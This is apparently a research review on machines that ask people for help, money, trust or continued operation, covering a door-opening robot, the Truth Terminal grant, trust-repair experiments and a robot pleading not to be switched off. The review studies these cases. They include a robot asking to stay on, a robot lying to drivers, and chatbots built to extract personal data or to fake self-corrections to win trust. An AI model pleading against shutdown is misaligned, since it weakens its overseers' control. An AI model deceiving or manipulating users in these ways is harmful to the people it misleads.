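In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student residences on evenings in March 2016. The robot said "Hello! Would you let me in?" in a synthetic voice. If a person kept walking, it added "Please!" It could answer questions with "Yes", "No" or "My name is Gaia".

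A hidden operator steered the robot and selected these prewritten lines, so this was a Wizard of Oz experiment. The robot could follow a person inside only if that person held the door or pressed the wheelchair-access button, which made it easy to see who had granted the request.

Students had good reasons not to let the robot in. Signs at the entrances discouraged them from letting anyone follow them in, and less than a week earlier they had all received an email about thieves who got in that way. The robot had a camera, and Harvard had received several bomb threats over the previous four years.

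The robot asked some participants inside the building to let it out and others outside to let it in. It also asked the rest to let it in, but posed as a delivery robot from an invented company called Robot Grub. It carried a box of cookies from a popular local shop in a clear case with Robot Grub's name on it, and added, "I am making a delivery."

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
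|---|---|---|
| Let the plain robot out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Let the plain robot in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Let the delivery robot in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own let the delivery robot in four times as often as the plain one. The samples were small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 46% for the plain robot and from about 53% to 92% for the delivery robot, but these ranges do not overlap. Many people who met the plain robot called the situation weird or said they couldn't tell what it wanted. Nobody who met the delivery robot gave that as a reason for their decision, and almost all of them thought it was delivering cookies.

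The disguise changed the robot's appearance, cargo and words all at once, so the experiment can't show whether the spoken reason mattered. A robot that carried the cookies but said only "Would you let me in?" might have done just as well. The reason also described a job rather than a need, and it implied that a resident was waiting for food, so students may have opened the door for that person's sake. In the money games of von Schenk and colleagues, people were likewise more generous to a machine when another person stood to gain.

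The experiment provides no evidence about politeness either. The robot said "Please!" to people who were ignoring it, so there is no comparable group who ignored it and heard nothing more.

### Groups, exits and other doors

One person holding the door is enough to let the robot in, so groups would help more often than individuals even if their members decided independently. If each person had a 19% chance of helping, a group of average size (2.4 people) would let the robot in about 40% of the time. Groups let the plain robot in 71% of the time, which suggests people behaved differently in company. Booth and colleagues think the presence of others reassured people or led them to suppress their doubts. But people chose whether to arrive in a group, and those coming home with friends may have been in a more playful mood.

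Booth and colleagues had expected people to help the robot leave more readily than enter, since a departing robot poses less of a threat. Of the people who were alone, 40% of 10 helped it leave and 19% of 16 helped it enter. The difference was not statistically significant, but samples this small could easily miss a real difference of that size, so the results do not establish the paper's conclusion that people were as likely to help the robot enter as leave.

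One student heard the request, backed away and used another door about 20 metres across the courtyard. Some shoppers in the supermarket experiment avoided the fund-raisers in the same way. In the robot experiment, the researchers ran after people who avoided the door to interview them and ask for permission to include them in the study. Another student shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard knew about the experiment and let both the student and the robot in, but the researchers counted the encounter as a refusal.

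### Opening the door to a possible bomb

In 15 of the 72 trials, participants said that the robot might be a bomb. They helped it anyway in 13 of these (87%), compared with 51% of the trials in which nobody mentioned a bomb.

Booth and colleagues suggest that people assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the residences have staff and guards. The interviews may also have produced part of the difference. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, which encourages people to list worries. They asked people who had refused why they refused, and those people could answer without mentioning every fear. In another 18 trials, participants declined the interview, so they could have mentioned a bomb only at the door. If people who hurried past the robot were also more likely to decline the interview, the study would undercount fears among those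 who refused to help.

The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), so the experiment does not establish that people who fear a bomb are more helpful. Some people let the robot in and said minutes later that it could have been carrying a bomb, though some of them may have thought of the danger only when the researchers asked.

People let the robot in for various reasons, and trust was only one of them. The researchers nevertheless count every successful entry as "overtrust", which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. A student who suspected a bomb and opened the door did not hold that belief. One student said she let the delivery robot in only to share a video of it on Snapchat.

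Trust probably played some part, since people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38). But they rated their trust after the encounter, so some may have chosen ratings that matched what they had just done.

### Whether people thought someone was in control

Booth and colleagues found no significant link between whether participants helped the robot and whether they said they believed it was acting on its own. However, 61% of those who thought someone was controlling the robot spoke to it directly, compared with 33% of those who thought it was autonomous.

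*Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes a contrary result from an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues. Participants responded positively when a human made a request through a remote dialogue system, but ignored a robot when it gave the instruction itself. People in the dormitory study only had to hold a door for a few seconds, so they may not have cared who was asking. That study's sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers did not randomly assign what participants believed.

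It is also unclear how often people would have let a human stranger through the same door. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report on undercover agents who tried in 1999 to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. If anything, this suggests that people are more willing to hold a door for a person than for a robot, but airports and student residences differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

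### Sad, happy and playful robots

The dormitory robot used the same flat tone with everyone. Other researchers have varied the way a robot makes its request, but they mostly asked people whether they would help.

*Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) is an early study of politeness in robots' requests for help. *Robots in Need* (Daly, Bremner and Leonards, 2020) examined the effect of emotion in an online study. Participants watched videos of a robot that was stuck behind an obstruction until a person freed it. They were more willing to help when the robot behaved happily or sadly than when it remained neutral. Pity alone would not explain why the happy robot did better than the neutral one. Any display of emotion may make a robot more likeable, or may make it clearer that the robot is trying to do something.

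A sad story can give people a reason to help a robot. *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked participants whether they were willing to help a robot as it gradually stopped working properly. A sad narrative significantly affected both their willingness to help throughout the interaction and whether they felt empathy for the robot. People with more experience of robots were more willing to help, which suggests that sympathy for robots does not depend entirely on unfamiliarity.

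Playfulness may work without an appeal to pity. Yu et al. (2024) had 24 people meet robots in a virtual-reality street, where some robots asked for help aloud and others turned helping into a game. The playful approach made people more willing to help, and they considered the spoken requests less polite. In the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues, humour also made people more likely to grant a human's request, while the word "please" had no significant effect. The virtual-reality sample was very small, but both results suggest robot designers may gain more by making a request enjoyable than by making it courteous.

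A request that amuses people at first may irritate them when it is repeated. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues studied robots that need help in an office. They warn that a robot may annoy people if it asks too often or at the wrong moment. Booth and colleagues' dormitory experiment could not detect this irritation because it excluded people who had already heard about the robot. They accept that some students may have complied because the encounter was so unusual.

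Their robot also worked from a short script. When a member of one group asked "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card that opens the door, the robot repeated its request without answering, and the group let it in anyway. A robot connected to a current language model could have invented an excuse, so a robot that lies might succeed more often today than the robot did in 2016, or less often if people have become more suspicious of machines that talk.

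### Truth Terminal and its 50,000 dollars

The best-known example of an AI system asking for money in front of a large online audience is Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter) that posts text from a language model. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, created Truth Terminal. According to the LessWrong post *Truth Terminal*, he trained one of Meta's Llama models on about 500 strange conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude, together with a paper he had written about a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. The account began posting on 17 June 2024. It had only a few dozen followers at first, according to the journalist Burt Helm.

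Ayrey posted an image showing what Truth Terminal had told him it would do with five million dollars. Andreessen saw the post, began talking to the account and said he was interested in giving it money to see what it would do. Truth Terminal replied with plans that included making a film and launching a cryptocurrency. People often simplify these events into a story in which an AI asked a billionaire for money and got it.

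Andreessen then asked whether a grant would be acceptable. The Daily Dot reports that Truth Terminal answered with a list of things it could use:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| A better CPU (the computer's main processor) | Not stated |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training of its model | $10,000–15,000 |
| "Financial security" | $20,000–30,000 |
| A stipend for its creator | "A little bit of money" |

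Marc Andreessen called an AI agent's terms "acceptable" and asked for a bitcoin address, according to IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* (2024). Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the transfer to 9 July, less than a month after the agent's account first posted.

The list consists mostly of stated needs, some more plausible than others. An AI system can use a better processor and further training, much as a robot can use electricity. It is harder to see what financial security means for a program, but it was the more expensive of the two priced items. Together they come to between 30,000 and 45,000 dollars, which is less than Andreessen sent.

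He had raised the idea of giving money before he saw the list, so the list may have influenced the amount without persuading him to give. Even that influence is uncertain, because nobody knows what he would have sent if Truth Terminal had named a sum without reasons.

### Who approved the posts and held the money

Ayrey said at the time that the account's tweets were "its own", but that he filtered them for prejudice and dangerous ideas before they appeared. By his description, the model wrote the request and Ayrey decided whether to publish it. Protos reports that he later admitted the system was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. Protos also reports that he could change the system's code or shut it down at any time.

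Accounts differ on who controlled the wallet. The LessWrong post says that the money went to Ayrey's own wallet, and IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says he tweeted that he was in charge of the bot's wallet. All Global News' unsigned article *Truth Terminal* describes a dedicated wallet from which Ayrey could withdraw money only together with a "council". The Daily Dot could not tell who controlled the wallet, but noted that its controller soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

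The first version is the most likely because it fits Ayrey's reported statement and his later plans. According to IQ.wiki, he said in October 2024 that he intended to transfer the wallets to legal entities such as trusts, which would have been unnecessary if he had not controlled them. Agnew introduces him as the project's "human operator" in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

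Most laboratory games leave open who benefits from a machine's money, but here it is fairly clear. Ayrey received the money, or at least decided how to spend it, and the request was openly for a payment to him. Granting it meant funding his art project as much as giving to a machine.

### Why Andreessen gave

*Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a summary of an episode of their podcast, confirms the grant but does not explain it. It describes the chatbot as autonomous and its posts as "often hilarious". That description and Andreessen's stated interest in seeing what the account would do with money suggest that he gave out of amusement and curiosity. There is no sign that he thought the model would suffer without the money.

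Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was paying Ayrey and that both men were playing up a good story. Helm also says the gift was apparently an attempt to fund Ayrey's project. An All Global News article, which is a weak source, says that Andreessen made contact before the transfer to check that the bot was genuine and to learn more about the project. If this is true, he must have known that a person was behind it. None of these accounts can establish what he was thinking, and he may have enjoyed giving to a fictional character while knowing who would hold the money.

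Andreessen's decision to give 50,000 dollars is weak evidence of what most people would do. For someone with a billion dollars, that is 0.005% of their wealth, the same share as five dollars for someone with 100,000 dollars. He also got public attention and material for a podcast in return, which an ordinary donor would not.

The case is also famous because the request succeeded. Nobody has counted the chatbot accounts that asked for money and received none, so there is no success rate to compare with the 19% or 76% recorded at the dormitory door.

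### Gifts that were also investments

The money that later reached Truth Terminal's wallets is even harder to interpret. On 10 October 2024, a user on X told the account about a new cryptocurrency called GOAT, which neither Ayrey nor the model had created. Early the next morning Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin, and 12 minutes later it did. Traders bought heavily, and GOAT reached a total value of about 300 million dollars within two weeks, according to Horowitz and Andreessen. Agnew puts the value of the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal at over a million dollars.

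Horowitz and Andreessen say that the grant prompted Truth Terminal's ambition to launch a coin. The LessWrong timeline contradicts this, because the model described plans that included a cryptocurrency before Andreessen made his offer.

Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens he had received as gifts. People who give such tokens may hope to profit from them, because a coin's price can rise when a well-known account mentions it. Another coin rose 30% within hours when Truth Terminal briefly endorsed it later that month. Such a gift may be more like paying for advertising than granting a request for help.

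### Cost, publicity and the person behind the request

| | Dormitory robot | Truth Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the giver | A few seconds, plus a share of the security risk | 50,000 dollars |
| Publicity | Friends and bystanders, and sometimes Snapchat | A public exchange on X, then press coverage and a podcast |
| Person behind the request | A hidden operator who selected the lines | A known creator who filtered the posts |

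Andreessen spent more than any participant in the experiments, but it was his own money. A student who let the robot in put several hundred other residents at risk. Laboratory games rarely include this kind of risk to others, and people may be more willing to grant a request when others would suffer most of the harm.

Publicity affected the two cases differently. Andreessen's gift made a little-known account famous and brought him attention too. At the dormitory, most people who helped gained nothing from publicity, but many participants asked the robot to repeat itself so that they could film it. Both machines benefited from being unusual. Students are unlikely to film delivery robots once they are common, and a second chatbot that asks a billionaire for a better processor is unlikely to make the news.

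The dormitory operator could also have kept the robot silent, and Ayrey could have blocked the list of demands. Students mostly could not tell whether anyone was controlling the robot, but Ayrey had publicly identified himself as the creator of Truth Terminal, so anyone could have asked him who would receive the 50,000 dollars.

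## Asking for trust: personal data and second chances after an error

Trust is harder to measure than whether someone gives a machine money or holds a door for it, because people may not learn for a long time whether their trust was wise. Many researchers ask participants how much they trust the machine, which can give a different result from observing whether they depend on it.

### A news website that asked for help

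Websites that want personal data usually promise the visitor something in return. In *How should ai systems talk to users when collecting their personal information?*, Liao and Sundar (2021) tested whether an AI system does better by asking for help. They built a mock-up of a news recommender called Mindz and recruited 330 people online. The published results cover 293 of them.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. In the help-seeking version, the AI asked users to share personal information to help it improve. In the help-providing version, it offered to pick news stories for them if they shared their data. A third version gave both reasons and a fourth gave neither. Everyone received the same recommendations, so their quality can't explain any difference in trust.

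"Power users", people familiar with technology, tended to trust the help-seeking version more, while other users favoured the version with both reasons. Penn State's account of the study, *How AIs ask for personal information is important for gaining user trust* (2021), adds that giving both reasons raised privacy concerns among power users but lowered them among other users.

The help-seeking message expresses a need that is more believable than a robot's need for money, because a recommender can use personal data to improve. The researchers, however, explain the message's success by their finding that power users experienced the system that asked for help as more social, which increased their trust and their intention to give it personal information. These users also rated its performance more highly, although it had performed no better.

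People trusted the AI less when it called itself "I" than when it called itself "this system". This result fits poorly with the explanation that sounding social is enough to earn trust. Perhaps a request for help gives the user something to do, whereas "I" only makes the machine sound like a person.

The study measured what people intended to disclose, not what they actually disclosed. It also didn't test requests made by a person, so it can't show whether the same wording works better or worse when a machine uses it. Each version had only about 73 participants, and the groups were smaller still when divided by expertise, so the difference between power users and others needs replication.

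A more recent experiment with language models measured what people actually disclosed. Chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal information obtained significantly more of it than a benign chatbot did. The most effective instructions relied on reciprocity, in which the chatbot offers something of its own to encourage the user to do the same. Participants rated these chatbots almost the same as the benign one on many measures, so they apparently noticed little of what was happening.

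Liao suggests that designers could use the Mindz results to make people more careful, for example by giving power users both reasons. A company that wants more data could use the same results to show each group the wording that worries it least.

### Apology, denial, explanation and promise

A machine that has made an error can ask for a second chance. Researchers call this kind of message trust repair, and Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual forms of it. The examples here use an imaginary delivery robot that has dropped a parcel.

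| Message | Example | What the person has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I dropped it." | The robot accepts the blame and regrets the error |
| Denial | "I didn't drop it." | Something else was responsible |
| Explanation | "The handle was wet." | The error had a particular cause |
| Promise | "I won't drop the next one." | The robot will do better in future |

Much of the research on machines starts from a 2004 experiment on people by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues. Participants played hiring managers and watched a video interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, a failure of competence, and in others of misfiling on purpose, a failure of integrity. Participants trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied the accusation when it concerned her competence, but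 the reverse was true when it concerned her integrity.

The usual explanation is that people treat one dishonest act as stronger evidence about someone than one mistake. A mathematician who solves a hard problem still seems impressive after a slip in addition, so admitting the slip damages trust very little. But people see a student who cheats once as a cheat, even if the student took every other exam honestly, so admitting dishonesty damages trust a great deal.

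### A robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tried the same combinations with a small humanoid robot called Echo. The 82 participants, with an average age of 21, each played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against it, in which both players scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally one player received a bonus that let them either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

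Before the third round, Echo said, "I promise I won't immobilize you." It then froze the participant's ship. Half the participants heard it exclaim "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which presented the broken promise as a mistake. The others heard "Yes! You're immobilized!", which presented it as deliberate. After the round, Echo either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied having pushed the button.

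In the next round the participant received a bonus and could retaliate by freezing Echo. Freezing Echo earned participants 58 points on average and blasting the asteroids earned 90, so those who retaliated usually gave up points. Responders in the ultimatum game similarly give up money to punish an unfair offer. After the game, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What Echo did and said | Froze Echo at the first chance | Average trust |
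|---|---|---|
| Mistake, then apology | 14% | 3.5 |
| Mistake, then denial | 29% | 2.7 |
| Deliberate act, then apology | 30% | 2.9 |
| Deliberate act, then denial | 60% | about 3.2 (calculated from the other reported averages) |

The ratings partly match the human finding. An apology for a mistake produced more trust than a denial. A denial of the deliberate act scored slightly above an apology for it, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, participants were twice as likely to retaliate after a denial of the deliberate act as after an apology for it (*p* = 0.057).

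The mismatch may have more to do with what participants saw than with Echo being a machine. Kim's participants had not seen the accountant file the taxes, so her denial could have been true, whereas Sebo's had just watched Echo freeze their ship and cheer. A human opponent who denied something so obvious might have provoked the same response, but Sebo's experiment did not include one.

When Echo apologised for the deliberate act, participants agreed more strongly that it had lied (6.5 out of 7) than when it denied the act (5.1). The apology included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did", which confirmed the broken promise. Admitting a deliberate act can therefore make a machine seem less honest, though in this game the admission also seemed to reduce retaliation.

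Sebo and colleagues did not measure trust before the error or include a group in which Echo said nothing, so their results can't show how much of the lost trust an apology restored. The urge to retaliate faded over participants' three chances to freeze Echo, and the deliberate act led to more retaliation than the mistake only at the first chance.

Twenty participants agreed afterwards that they had promised not to freeze Echo, and 18 of them never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise, compared with about half of the other 62. A machine's promise might leave users feeling bound even after the machine has broken it, but people who readily make promises to a robot may be more forgiving anyway.

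### Three errors in a row

An apology that seems reasonable after a first error can seem hollow when the same error happens again. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) compared all four messages after repeated errors by a robot co-worker. The experiment had 240 participants, and the robot made three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023).

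The study measured the robot's perceived trustworthiness as a whole and in three parts: ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person) and integrity. After repeated errors, no message fully restored trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, restoring the robot's perceived benevolence but not its perceived ability or integrity. Denials did worst on every measure.

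The pattern makes sense if people learn different things from a robot's words and its errors. An apology may suggest goodwill, but it doesn't show whether the robot can do the job, and the third mistake suggests that it can't. In Kim's experiment, an apology helped after a single failure of competence, which a listener could treat as an exception. A promise has a further weakness, since the next error breaks it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews evidence that a robot's broken promise reduces trust more than a failure after a simpler message.

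Robert sees the result as support for the adage "three strikes and you're out". But the participants worked only with a robot, so the experiment does not show whether people would treat a human colleague differently after three errors. Incomplete recovery of trust is also not necessarily bad, because anyone who trusted the robot as much after three errors as before the first would be ignoring what they had seen.

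### An apology for a lie

In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied apologies after a machine had deliberately deceived people. 341 people online and 20 in person drove a simulated car to get a friend to hospital in an emergency. A robot assistant falsely warned that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When asked about the warning at the end, the robot gave one of several replies. Participants rated their trust before the drive and again after the reply.

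None of the replies fully restored trust. The most effective was a bare "I'm sorry" that did not admit to deception. Among the replies that admitted it, the most effective explained that the robot had lied to stop the driver from speeding.

The bare apology probably worked because people expect false information from a machine to be a malfunction. A driver who hears only "I'm sorry" can assume that a sensor failed and forgive a failure of competence, when the robot had in fact lied. This resembles the finding that people lose trust when they admit dishonesty. But Kim and colleagues also found that people who deny wrongdoing are trusted less than if they had apologised, once the denial turns out to be a lie. A vague apology could also reduce trust once the driver learned the truth.

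### Forgiving people and machines

Unlike these three experiments, *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared a machine with a person, and it found no differences between human and robot partners. When a partner explained that it had let the participant down by mistake, the explanation repaired all three parts of trustworthiness, but an explanation that it had done so by choice repaired only perceived ability. People apparently distinguish between mistakes and deliberate acts in robots too.

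Evidence on denial is mixed. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, after failures of both competence and integrity. Research on trust between people would have favoured denial after a failure of integrity. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that denying a mistake helped a robot, as did justifying it or promising to improve. The studies may disagree because some denials are easier to believe than others. Researchers could test this by varying how clearly participants see the error happen.

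Trust-repair messages of any kind seem to achieve little. Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies (3,763 participants) that compared a repair message with no message, and they found a small overall benefit. Esterwood calls the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best.

After an error, compensating for the damage may work better than talking about it. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its partner down. Compensation was the most effective response, raising both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. Unlike a promise, compensation gives the person something even if the robot fails again.

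### Trusting a machine and relying on it

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Someone who tells a researcher that a navigation app is trustworthy is expressing trust, while someone who follows its directions without looking at a map is relying on it, whether or not they trust it.

How much people rely on a robot and how much they say they trust it can move in opposite directions. In the study of voice and repair, people relied more on a robot with a modern synthetic voice during a game, but said in questionnaires that they trusted the one with the default robot voice more. The timing of a repair message can also affect reliance. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which people decided whether to follow a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. Fewer followed it if it had delivered its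 repair message after its earlier failure.

People also rely on chatbots they say they don't trust. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One woman's chatbot repeatedly told her that a presentation for investors was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because it had helped her in other ways. A medical student whose chatbot invented a figure in answer to a question about investing said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

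These users forgave errors because they found the tool useful, which would explain why an apology has so little further effect. But the researchers recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so they would have missed anyone who had given up after a bad experience. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which makes its own chatbot.

An appeal that raises trust without making the machine more reliable can harm the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, that acting on a wrong answer costs 50 dollars, and that checking takes 3 dollars' worth of time and catches every error. Checking is worthwhile, because an unchecked answer costs 5 dollars on average. Then the chatbot apologises for a mistake so convincingly that the user believes it now gets only 4% of answers wrong. The expected loss appears to be 2 dollars, so the user stops checking.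 The true error rate is still 10%, so the user is now 2 dollars worse off per answer on average.

The same apology would help a user who had become too suspicious. If the true error rate were 2%, each unchecked answer would cost only 1 dollar on average, and the user would save 2 dollars per answer by no longer checking. The user needs a way to tell these cases apart, which the apology doesn't provide because it is the same in both.

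### Chatbots that correct themselves

Language models can vary their apologies to suit the error, but experiments have mostly measured people's opinions of them. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. Participants chose between three kinds of apology, two at a time: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error and one that expressed sympathy for its effects.

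Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy when the chatbot had given a woman stereotyped career advice, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. Every option contained an apology, so the study can't show whether apologising is better than correcting the error without comment.

The explanation for the invented citation was that the chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. A user who believed this should expect the problem to recur and trust the next citation less. This may be why participants said they would be less likely to trust a chatbot's next answer after an invented citation than after an ordinary factual error.

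In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk and made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrected people's beliefs equally well, but participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when either of the others did.

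Research on people has also found that those who correct their own errors seem more credible. Sen and Lee's results do not establish their conclusion that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. Participants did not rate Drew's trustworthiness before the correction, and no group saw the error go uncorrected. Drew may have lost trust in every group, but less when it corrected itself. The reported statistics also imply that the comparison covered only 102 of the 120 participants.

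The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so neither showed how often Drew would catch its other mistakes. Some participants still took the correction as a sign that Drew was honest and willing to check its claims. A company could build a chatbot that corrects a few harmless errors for show, and so gain trust in answers that nobody has checked.

### Admitting doubt

How certain a language model sounds can also affect people's trust before any error comes to light. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) attributes models' overconfidence partly to training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. It also cites a finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, so a model can admit some doubt without necessarily losing its users' trust.

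Admitting doubt helps users if it leads them to reject wrong answers rather than right ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied the accountant) compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The doubtful phrasing made users less confident in the system and less likely to accept its answers. Accounts differ on whether it also made users more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) says the experiment showed no gain, but Kim and colleagues' own 2024 paper reports one and attributes it to users accepting fewer wrong answers. The original paper is the better authority on its own data. But a model that said "I'm not sure" before every answer would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

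Explanations can also make people rely more on an AI system without improving the decisions they make with it, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the sources do little to support the claim.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a language model ask outright to be trusted and then measure people's reliance on it. The closest evidence is about stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that an AI system's stated confidence affects whether people accept its answers less than the accuracy they have observed does. This gives users some protection against empty assurances if they find out which answers were wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom or an unfamiliar law may never find out.

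## Robots that object to being switched off or shut away

When a robot pleads to stay on, a person may hesitate before switching it off or may leave it running. Only leaving it running grants the request, but a long hesitation is easily confused with this because it looks like reluctance. In one well-known experiment, participants waited up to half a minute on average, and then all of them switched the robot off.

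Researchers wrote the pleas in these experiments in advance, and hidden operators controlled the robots in all four main experiments. None of the experiments shows how people respond to a machine that produces its own objection.

### A robot afraid of the dark

In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They thought they were helping to test an algorithm.

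The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a social or a functional version of the robot. The social version joked, talked about its tastes and said it was looking forward to its birthday. The functional version kept to the task, with remarks such as "Your answer has been recorded."

At the end, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that the data had to be saved and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nobody had mentioned this choice before. The robot stayed silent with about half the participants, but to the others it said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would not get light again.

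Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. The sample is small, so the true rate after a plea could be from about 19% to 45%, but the difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). Whether the robot had been social or functional did not significantly affect the decision.

It did make a difference to how long people waited. The table covers only participants who tried to switch the robot off.

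| Earlier behaviour | Robot's response | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Plea | 6.2 seconds |
| Social | Silence | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | Plea | 14.4 seconds |
| Functional | Silence | 4.3 seconds |

The plea made people wait about ten seconds longer to switch off the robot when it had been functional, but only about a second longer when it had been social. This interaction was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016). Horstmann and colleagues had instead predicted that people would wait longest before switching off a social robot that pleaded.

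They suggest that participants needed time to make sense of the functional robot's plea because it suddenly expressed fear after ten minutes of flat, task-focused remarks. Those who had met the social version were already used to hearing it talk about its feelings.

The 14.4-second average may be longer than a typical person waited. The other reported averages imply that this group contained only about 14 people, and their waiting times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds. The average and standard deviation would be almost the same if three people had waited 43 seconds and the other eleven had waited 6.5 seconds. Most of the group might therefore have waited hardly longer than the people who heard the social robot plead.

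The waiting times are also harder to interpret because they leave out the 14 people who never tried to switch the robot off, who may have been the ones the plea affected most. Reporting the share of robots still on after 5, 10 or 60 seconds would have combined both measures and counted everyone.

### Why people left it on

The 14 people who left the robot on gave their reasons afterwards, and some gave more than one.

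| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| They felt sorry for the robot | 8 |
| They did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| They believed they had a free choice | 3 |
| They wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Its behaviour surprised them | 1 |

One man said a good person does not want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to feel fear. Some participants in the AI Harm Game similarly explained their restraint by the kind of person they wanted to be.

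The researchers explain the long waits mainly by surprise, although only one person mentioned it. These findings are compatible, because an unexpected plea may make people stop and think, while its content may lead some of them to leave the robot on. The results fit this explanation, since the robot's earlier behaviour affected the delay but had no clear effect on the decision. But only 14 people left the robot on, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the decision.

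Liking the robot did not explain the delay either. Participants liked the social version better, but those who liked the robot more did not wait longer to switch it off. They did report somewhat more stress afterwards, so a company that made its robot more likeable might make switching it off more unpleasant without making people less likely to do it.

The robot's plea made people who were enthusiastic about technology wait longer, but it had little effect on people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the enthusiasts were curious about what the robot would do next. If so, part of their delay reflected interest rather than concern.

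The 30% of participants who granted the robot's request to stay on also gave up nothing by doing so. Participants had no use for a robot that was off, and the experimenter had not asked them to save power or finish by a certain time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what people would give up to keep a robot running.

### The missing neutral sentence

The robot in the comparison group said nothing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the plea's content from the surprise of hearing the robot speak. Even a neutral remark from the functional robot might have made participants think the session was not over, giving them a reason to leave it on that was unrelated to its feelings.

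What the robot said probably affected the decision, since most of the people who left it on mentioned its fear or its wishes. But they gave their reasons afterwards, and "I felt sorry for it" may be easier to write down than "I wasn't sure whether we had finished". In another experiment, people were less inclined to hit a robot with a hammer if they had been given a backstory about its personality and experiences, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. Information about a robot can apparently discourage people from harming it even when the robot does not surprise them by speaking.

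Four versions of the robot's last remark would separate these explanations:

| Robot's remark | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| "The data transfer has now started." | Unexpected speech |
| "Please leave me switched on." | A request |
| "Please leave me switched on. I am scared of the dark." | A stated fear |

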